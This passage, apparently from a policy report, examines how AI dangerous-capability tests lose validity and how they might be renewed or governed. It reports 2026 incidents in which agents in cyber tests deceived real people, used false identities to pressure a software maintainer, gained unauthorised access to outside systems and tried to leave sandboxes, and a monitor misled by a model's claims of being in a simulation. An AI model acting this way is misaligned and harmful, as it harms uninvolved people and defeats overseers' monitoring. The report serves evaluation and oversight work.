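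The flat region probably explains part of what happened in January. Both versions of GPT-4 in the table had time horizons between 3 and 9 minutes, a range where a slight change in estimated ability causes a large change in the time horizon. The 57% fall for GPT-4 1106 may therefore reflect only a small change in its measured ability. But the fall still lowered the starting point of the trend since 2023, which made later progress look steeper.

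Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did, by all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The strongest models' curves hardly changed.

They also found that repeated attempts provide less information than METR's formula implies. If every attempt were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried. The actual figure was 83%. Evaluators linking two suites will therefore usually learn more from running an old model on more tasks than from running it again on the same ones.

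In the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities directly, rescaled to fit the axis of METR's chart, and the points almost matched the published time horizons. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the labels in minutes and hours are doubtful. They did not dispute the exponential growth, but warned that tasks longer than those in the current suite might not follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again at, say, several days, time horizons in that range could rise quickly with little real improvement.

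### Why the trend is more reliable than the time horizons

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without usable human times, METR estimates the length itself, and it thinks 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much these errors could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR normally averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people for whom the task was too hard or too slow. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

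METR's own analysis suggests an error in the other direction. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the estimates for the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those estimates by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Because there are plausible corrections in both directions, an estimate of 12 hours could easily be several hours too high or too low.

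The doubling time is much less sensitive, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the time horizons are too short by that factor, so every point on METR's chart is too low by the same distance and the slope of the line is unchanged.

Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. For example, stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to the others. If this error grew to a factor of two as the measured time horizon rose 100-fold, from 4 minutes to 400, the true rise would be 200-fold and the true doubling time about 13% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with public data and asked METR for more data.

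The evidence that time horizons have grown exponentially is strong, and neither the January revision nor the later reanalyses overturned it. The pace is less certain, because the January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The time horizon of any single model is the least certain, so a developer that set a threshold at 40 hours, for example, could not tell whether a model estimated at 25 hours had crossed it.

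### Linking many tests with a capability index

A capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, extends the same idea from two versions of one test to many different tests. The method resembles item-response theory but uses whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model a single ability value.

The index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 30% and model B scores 60% on test 1. Model B scores 20% and model C scores 50% on test 2, which is harder. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is 1.25 log-odds units ahead of A, and C is 1.39 ahead of B. C is therefore 2.64 ahead of A, and would score about 86% on test 1. Developers can retire saturated benchmarks and add harder ones without starting a new scale, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new benchmarks.

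The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the slopes. If test 2 has a slope of 2, so that scores on it rise twice as steeply with ability, the same results put C only 0.69 units ahead of B. Progress from B to C is then about half as great as progress from A to B, whereas with a slope of 1 it was slightly greater. The order of the models stays the same, but progress now appears to be slowing down instead of speeding up.

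METR ran into this difficulty when it used Anthropic's internal index to assess the company's rate of progress. The result depended heavily on the assumed spread of task difficulty. An index is therefore more reliable for showing which of two models is stronger than for measuring the gap between them. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a twofold change in pace, so applying it requires measuring the size of a change, which an index does less reliably.

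Epoch AI has since switched its own index to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that its margins of error are better justified and that it lets users compare two models directly. The method produces a range of plausible abilities for every model at once, so it can give the probability that one model is really ahead of another. That probability still depends on the assumption that a single ability explains all the results.

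General ability does not guarantee good results on every kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. Linking two versions of a biology test requires anchor tasks from biology. A general index is a poor way to link them because a model can improve in one narrow area of biology while its overall ability stays the same or falls.

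Converting an index score into a time horizon adds another uncertain step. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined estimates that others had made by extrapolating the relationship between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times the time horizon OpenAI had measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's internal figure. Naam concluded that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

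The comparison does not show which part of the conversion failed. The relationship between the index and time horizons may not hold for stronger models, and the companies' real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Testing a few models on both METR's tasks and the companies' internal tasks, with the same scaffold and definition of success, would help distinguish the two explanations.

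## Does routine testing miss new kinds of danger?

Even perfectly linked scores track only the capabilities that the tasks measure. Test designers write tasks for the routes to harm they can think of, so if a model gains a dangerous ability that no task requires, its score stays the same. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents taking a routine hacking test in July 2026 tried to deceive real people who had nothing to do with it. The institute learned of this from its general security monitoring.

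### Weak tests and missing tests

A test for a known danger can lose sensitivity. A virology test, for example, may start to miss capable models because its grader rejects a new but correct method. Evaluators can repair that test because they know which capability it should detect. But better graders, more attempts and a newer scaffold will not reveal a danger that nobody has written a task for.

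The formula for a low score shows the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and that the test clears 95% of models without it. If the test flags 90% of the models that do have it, a low score leaves a chance of

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%.

If sensitivity falls to 50%, the chance that a model with a low score has the capability is 0.10 / 0.86, or 11.6%. If no task relates to the capability, the test flags models that have it just as often as models that lack it, which in this example is 5% of the time. The chance that a model with a low score has the capability is then 0.19 / 0.95, or 20%, the same as before the test.

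Missing tasks also limit how much reassurance the rest of the suite can give. Suppose the same model has an independent 5% chance of having another dangerous capability that the suite does not cover. If the test for the first capability has 90% sensitivity, a low score leaves a 7.4% chance that the model has at least one of the two. Even a test that never missed the first capability would reduce this only to 5%. If the model also scored low on an equally good test for the second capability, the chance would fall to about 3%. The 5% is invented, though, and developers have no good way to estimate the real figure for dangers they have not thought of.

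Untested abilities often improve along with tested ones, so low scores across a broad suite are some evidence that an untested ability is also weak. But abilities don't always improve together. Anthropic found that its small model Haiku 5.5 beat much stronger models on one part of an RNA test.

### Why developers rarely know a test's sensitivity

Developers have few models, if any, that they know can help someone build a biological weapon, so they have little to check a test against. Even if a test flagged ten out of ten such models, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 74%. Ten versions of one developer's model would provide even less evidence, because similar models tend to get the same result.

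Evaluators can make artificial examples of what they want to detect, but the test results then depend on how they make them. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes an experiment on monitors, which are AI models that review an agent's actions and flag harmful ones. The same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. The measured sensitivity of a dangerous-capability test could similarly depend on which example models evaluators use.

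### The cyber evaluation incidents of 2026

AISI designed its July exercise to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for agents to attack) with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The agents had to find a protected piece of data, so the natural score was how often they succeeded.

In 10 of the runs, agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

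Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete the task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents went outside the task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

The behaviour varied greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of 43 runs for Claude Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models. Some runs also influenced later ones, although a success rate treats every run as a separate attempt. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

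The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the 28th. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them with automated scans and expert reading. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself. It also routinely gave agents open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

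Anthropic found four incidents in its own records in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cyber tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models they had no internet access. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, six months after releasing the model. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the internet through a configuration error, in tests run by the security company Irregular.

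Anthropic now regards leaving one set of exercises out of Mythos 5's training as a mistake, but its alignment tests had given little warning. The exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. During development, Anthropic trained one version with them and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and the scores looked ordinary because they were close to those of the previous model, Mythos Preview. Staff found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

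These incidents mainly showed what models tend to do, which capability tests are not designed to measure. They also showed a route to harm that differs from the one behind most cyber tasks, which test whether a model could help a criminal. In the AISI exercise, the risk came from a capable agent working for researchers on a legitimate task with its safeguards off, even though nobody wanted to attack the software project.

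Some gaps are in the safeguards around a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were missing from contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Biology tests measure what the model can do, so they could not have revealed that the filters were off.

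### How AISI and Anthropic responded

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records, was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. It made three main changes:

- Evaluators must now justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- New monitoring follows each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task.
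- Evaluators design each test on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and check that the task is correctly specified and has a permitted solution.

Checking that a task has a permitted solution also makes the scores more accurate, because failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The internet controls restrict an agent's access, so it may do worse than a real attacker would. AISI aims to keep its evaluations as realistic as they need to be.

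Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in two steps. In its report on Mythos Preview, it kept the rating at very low but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In the Risk Report of 14 August, it then raised the rating to low.

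AISI's incident was probably not the main cyber incident behind that increase, because the Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July and the agents' actions in AISI's exercise began ten days later.

### What routine runs contribute

Routine testing found this behaviour, which a few exploratory sessions could easily have missed. If each run had an independent 1-in-35 chance of going outside the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest, a tester would need 104 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At Mythos 5's rate, 13 runs would be enough. An expert who tried Sol ten times would have about a 75% chance of missing the behaviour.

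Routine runs also leave records that evaluators can search once they know what to look for. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to 481 million. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

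Automation also gives experts time to look for dangers that no existing task tests for. But a developer has to set that time aside, because with a new model about every three weeks, the hours saved on one release can easily go into routine tests of the next.

A fair comparison of routine and exploratory testing would give two teams the same model and the same number of hours. One team would run the standard suite and the other would explore freely. Researchers would later count how many of the serious problems found in real use each team had caught. The 2026 incidents are a poor substitute for this experiment, because no team explored the same models for the same time. But they suggest that exploration can fail too. Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 looked for misbehaviour but did not reveal how severe the problem was.

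Monitoring a model in use can reveal problems that both approaches miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A 24-hour review is poorly suited to long tasks, such as the runs in Anthropic's cyber incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

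### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find behaviour that a score does not capture, but serious cases can be very rare. The first three Anthropic incidents consisted of six runs among about 141,000 transcripts. Someone who read 500 of these at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the six. People therefore need AI models to do the first reading, and the incidents revealed several ways this can go wrong.

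An AI search can overlook whole groups of records. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR's ongoing independent investigation.

An agent's excuses can also mislead an AI reader. In one transcript, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that transcript, but about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the reasoning helped. The monitor caught the incident, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it caused. Evaluators who have the reasoning should therefore run the AI reader both with and without it.

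People can also rely too heavily on what models write. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were attacking simulated targets. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its first account had made this mistake.

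Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

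AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. This check matters because a summary of a 30-hour run can easily repeat the agent's own account of what it did.

### Exploring by hand and by machine

In open-ended testing, experts change their approach as they learn how a model behaves. They can follow up an odd result without waiting for someone to turn it into a task. Anthropic's researchers tested this way in the summer of 2026, when they searched for serious misbehaviour in simulations with models from six companies. They were motivated partly by a real event, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, apparently to coerce him into accepting it.

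Results from exploratory testing are hard to compare between models. If testers find three problems in one model and one in the next, the second model may be safer, or its testers may have been less lucky or less skilled. A developer can make the comparison easier by checking older models for each newly discovered problem.

Software can take over part of the exploration. Anthropic has an AI auditor that sets up simulated situations and adapts them to try to bring out bad behaviour. It can try far more situations than a person could, but it pushes models towards misbehaviour, so it probably finds higher rates than a fixed test would. An AI also writes the people in its simulations, which can reveal to the model being tested that the situation is simulated. A person still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, so the auditor may not report a danger that its instructions do not describe.

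### Turning incidents into tasks

After an incident, evaluators can recreate its conditions and run the new test on every later model. Anthropic had never tested models on a cyber exercise that had both conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution, but its pre-release tests now include one. It also built scenarios in which an agent could finish ordinary software work only by probing or escaping its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in.

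The two sets of results, in percentages of runs, differ sharply for some models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cyber exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cyber runs. A developer with only the sandbox test would have concluded that the problem was gone. Anthropic is cautious about the exact percentages and the ranking of the models, partly because the models that took harmful actions correctly judged the situation to be at least partly fake.

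Anthropic also went back and measured what it calls biased reasoning, a model's habit of interpreting evidence selectively to justify a preferred action. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, most models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The habit had therefore been present for more than a year before Anthropic measured it systematically, and the model in the most serious incident did not have the worst average. A test based on an incident may measure one cause of that incident without predicting which model will cause the next one.

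Anthropic now trains its models to stop when a task is impossible and also tests them on impossible tasks. As with any test that resembles training, a better score would be more convincing if it came from types of impossible task that Anthropic had kept out of training.

### Planting a capability

A planted-capability check measures a test's sensitivity directly. Researchers take a model that lacks a skill, train a copy to have it, and confirm the skill by an independent method. They then give the copy to evaluators who do not know what it can do. If the routine test clears the copy, it has missed a capability known to be there. For the most dangerous subjects, the researchers would need to use a harmless skill of similar difficulty, because teaching a model to make weapons would create the danger the test is meant to detect.

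Anthropic ran a similar test for a tendency instead of a capability. It built a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that the test would measure willingness and not hacking skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38% of runs. At that rate, the chance of ten runs all missing the tendency is below 1%. This makes the production models' results more convincing, because it shows that the simulation could bring out the behaviour in a model inclined towards it.

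A planted skill may be easier to detect than one a model developed during ordinary training, just as AISI's monitor caught some artificial attacks much more easily than others. Researchers would learn more by planting the skill in several ways and reporting the lowest detection rate. The check can estimate sensitivity only for a danger someone has already thought of.

### Can AI design the missing tests?

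AI models could in principle propose tests that people have overlooked. The November 2026 METR update by Kinniment and colleagues included a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The same account is more encouraging about newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which METR rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a model can clear the bar without being really useful to METR, but Newsroom America does not define the bar.

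Models have become strong at coding and maths through training in which software can check an answer at once. Designing good evaluations is hard to teach this way because it may take months to learn whether a new test detects an important danger. A model that designs evaluations may also share blind spots with the model it tests, especially if the same company trained both. Evaluators could check for this by choosing an incident that happened after the training of several developers' models, asking those models to propose test tasks without telling them about the incident, and seeing whether any of the tasks would have caught it.

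## Who decides when a test is refreshed or retired?

In most cases the developer decides when to write new tasks, repair old ones or stop relying on a score, and few outside rules limit that choice. The EU's code for AI developers calls for valid tests but sets no date for renewing them. The US president has ordered federal agencies to maintain a cyber test, but the test is classified.

### Six decisions in a test's working life

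A team can make these decisions case by case or write rules for them in advance. The rules in this table are examples with invented numbers.

| Decision | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Admission | A task enters the suite only if a known solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and two experts who did not write the task agree on the answer. |
| Health check at each run | The team regrades 100 reference answers before testing a new model. If the grader disagrees with the experts on five more answers than last time, the team reports no score until it knows why. |
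| Repair | The team fixes a faulty task within ten working days or removes it. It then regrades or reruns the previous two models and issues a new version number. |
| Replacement of an exposed task | If a private task's solution appears online, or a model can recite the task's files, a reserve task of similar difficulty replaces it. |
| Demotion to a trend measure | Once three models in a row pass the expert mark, passing it no longer affects release decisions. The team keeps running the test to compare models. |
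| Retirement | The team stops running the test when the five best models are statistically tied near the maximum, or when more than a fifth of the tasks are faulty. |

Parts of this resemble current practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises outside evaluators to record what a test claims to measure, inspect its questions by hand and check for saturation before choosing it. METR put its 73 new tasks through quality checks before adding them in January 2026. Of the 53 tasks it updated, 26 needed a new estimate of how long people take to complete them, so repair involves more than fixing instructions and scoring code.

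The Virology Capabilities Test would qualify for demotion under the rule in the table, since Anthropic's recent models all pass the expert average.

Written rules matter most for retirement. A developer that decides case by case could drop a test soon after it flags a model, and could probably justify this on technical grounds, because most tests have faults. A rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to assume the model may have the capability until a replacement test is ready.

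### Why replacements arrive late

Collecting human baselines is often the slowest part of renewing a test. After METR's January revision, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, one fewer than before.

Suppose the other 26 tasks take 16 hours on average, METR wants three successful attempts at each, and half of all attempts run the full time and fail. Measuring them would take about 2,500 hours, or roughly $250,000 at $100 an hour. A large developer could easily afford that. Finding enough people is harder, because they need the right skills and nobody can attempt the same task fresh twice. For 30 tasks that each take a month, three attempts at each would take about eight years of work, even if every attempt succeeded.

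Tests on dangerous subjects also need specialist task writers, who often need secure places to work. Few people know enough virology to write a realistic task, and a leaked task could help an attacker. Competitions can supply new material in some fields. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, describes 19 contests since September 2024 in which people tried to break models' safeguards. The company has paid over $1 million in prizes and uses the attacks in its own testing. These contests work because participants need only a computer. A contest to design weapons-related laboratory tasks would be much harder to run safely.

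Tests can also become obsolete faster than people can replace them. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater has an interest in making the agents sound impressive, but developers' results on public cyber tests point the same way. If a replacement took six months to build, a developer releasing models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 would release about nine in that time.

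Teams under this pressure may choose tasks that are easy to score. The international network warns that automation can favour abilities that a machine can easily grade over the ability evaluators care about. A refreshed suite could therefore be harder than the old one but less relevant to the real danger.

### Public tests or private ones

Anyone can inspect a public test, run it and compare the results. Zhu and colleagues could find scoring faults in seven of ten popular agent tests because the code was available. Public tests also make it harder for a developer to switch quietly to an easier format, since readers can look up the standard one. When several groups report results on the same test, an odd score is easy to notice.

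The main reasons to keep tests private are that tasks can leak and that the tasks themselves can be dangerous. A detailed set of tasks about making a weapon could help an attacker learn to make one. Keeping tasks private and changing them regularly reduces these risks but does not prevent saturation.

Outsiders have to trust whoever keeps a private test, and errors that make a model look safe may go uncorrected. A developer has a strong reason to complain when a faulty grader makes its model look dangerous, but much less reason to question the result when the grader rejects correct answers and makes the model look safe. Nobody else can see the answers to check them.

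Mixed designs keep the tasks private but publish much of the rest. Gray Swan, for example, publishes its results, methods and a log of changes. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* keeps its test data in a sealed environment, scores every model in the same way and posts the results. It shows how a government could run such a system, but its first tasks cover quantum dots, genomics and video, not dangerous capabilities.

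A stronger safeguard is to keep a sealed reserve of tasks. The test's designers write all the tasks together, then randomly divide them into a small public sample, a private set for regular use and the reserve. The public sample lets outsiders judge the tasks' quality. If a model later does much better on the regular set than on the reserve, the regular set has probably leaked or developers have tuned to it. Random division also avoids confusing the effects of exposure with differences in task type, a problem that complicated METR's comparison of public and private tasks.

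The reserve has to be large. Suppose leaks raise a model's score on 300 regular tasks from 50% to 65%, about the size of the effect Kouremetis and colleagues found on Cybench. A single run on an 80-task reserve would detect the difference only about two-thirds of the time. A 300-task reserve would detect it about 96% of the time, but would double the number of tasks the designers have to write. The reserve also becomes less reliable with use, because testing a closed model normally means sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

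For dangerous capabilities, a mixed design is better than a fully public or fully private one. Its main drawback is the cost, which is easier to justify if several developers share the test.

### Who should keep the test

Developers have the best access to their models. They can test versions without safeguards, search the training data for leaked tasks and start testing before a model is finished. They also have the most to gain from a low score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the teams that assess models from the teams that build them. This helps, but both teams still work for a company that wants to release the model.

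Independent evaluators have less to gain from a low score, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator that replaces an easy test with a harder one may worry that the developer won't invite it back. Contracts can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the evaluator publish without the developer's approval.

Governments can use classified knowledge of real attacks and do not need developers' fees. But a government can both write a test and judge its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the new US cyber test for this, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. It argues that no outsider has both the role and the expertise to catch errors. An intelligence agency may also want to use the hacking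 skills it is measuring.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation considers the added delay manageable.

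Government evaluators make mistakes. AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise included faulty instructions, but AISI published an account of what went wrong, so other evaluators could learn from it. Outsiders would be much less likely to hear about a similar fault in a classified test.

One sensible arrangement is for developers to run the tests, since they have the access, and for an outside body to control the reserve and have a veto over retiring tests. A developer could still stop using a bad test, but it would first have to convince the outside body, which has no stake in the release.

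### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring developers to keep tests valid. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate their most capable models with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The results of the full assessment before release must reflect the model and not a fault in the test (internal validity), carry over to real conditions (external validity), and come out the same when someone repeats the work (reproducibility). Developers must also include open-ended testing, which could reveal dangers that no existing task covers.

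The Code also protects private tests by barring developers from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Except in unusual cases, developers may not delay publication of outside evaluators' findings about a released model by more than 30 business days.

The Code sets no schedule for replacing tasks. Developers must review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. At one release every three weeks, about 17 models would come out in 12 months. Each release report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. A developer could use this description to give a test result an expiry date, but the Code does not require one.

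Two provisions could let an outdated test stay in use. The quick checks that developers run between full assessments, such as automated tests, need not meet the Code's standards of rigour. A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A much stronger model could meet that condition on a saturated benchmark by getting the same score as the earlier one. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a safety margin for measurement error and no other known reason to expect more risk. If the earlier model stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or carry out the full assessment.

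Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which gives the regulator some evidence for checking the tests. Five samples would include at least one visibly broken task about 67% of the time if a fifth of the tasks were broken, but only 23% of the time if one in twenty were. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. How much the Code leads developers to renew tests will depend largely on whether the AI Office is willing to say that a particular test is no longer state of the art.

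### What US rules require

The federal government has made itself responsible for maintaining a test of models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring them. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It does not cover biology or AI research.

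The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the agencies are maintaining the test well or how many models they have tested.

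NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a public draft of guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until the end of March. The guidance is advisory and is meant to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

State laws mainly require developers to publish what they do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework which, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, must describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. If NIST's guidance became an accepted standard, these developers would have to address it, though not necessarily adopt it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that large developers must also publish reports summarising their risk assessments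 and any outside evaluations.

A developer could meet these publishing duties while using a poor test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for the commitments. By the group's reading, a company could state that it does almost nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The advocacy group preferred New York's RAISE bill, which as of November 2025 required "reasonable safety protocols". Under that standard, a court could ask whether a developer should have relied on a worn-out test.

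The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports could reveal a danger that the tests missed, but only after something has gone wrong.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve the use of a saturated test that the framework requires. They could push the developer to replace that test if they also check whether it can still detect the capability.

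### Would naming a test in law freeze it?

A rule that names a test is easy to enforce, because the developer either ran it or did not. A rule that requires "state-of-the-art" tests is much vaguer, so a developer could argue for years that an old test still qualifies. But a named test could become a target for training, and developers might have to keep running it until lawmakers changed the rule.

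METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for complying with the EU Code, shows how quickly a list of tests can become outdated. Its example evaluations include Cybench, CVE-Bench, WMDP and LAB-Bench. By the time it appeared in August 2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, Zhu and colleagues had found scoring faults in CVE-Bench, and walkthroughs for many Cybench challenges were online. The template reduces the problem by stating that the framework does not require these tests. It also warns that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm.

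Naming a unit of measurement can cause similar problems. One of the template's thresholds for AI research is the ability to complete realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's general time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours with its public tasks and 7 without them. A regulator that used this figure as a substitute could find the model above or below the threshold depending on whether it counted the public tasks.

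Lawmakers could instead name the capability in the law and have a public body maintain a list of accepted tests, each with an expiry date. Developers would know which tests to run, and the body could replace a test without new legislation. Executive Order 14409 already separates the legal duty from the test, but keeps the test secret. A public list could give each test's purpose, version, expiry date and reason for retirement while keeping the tasks private.
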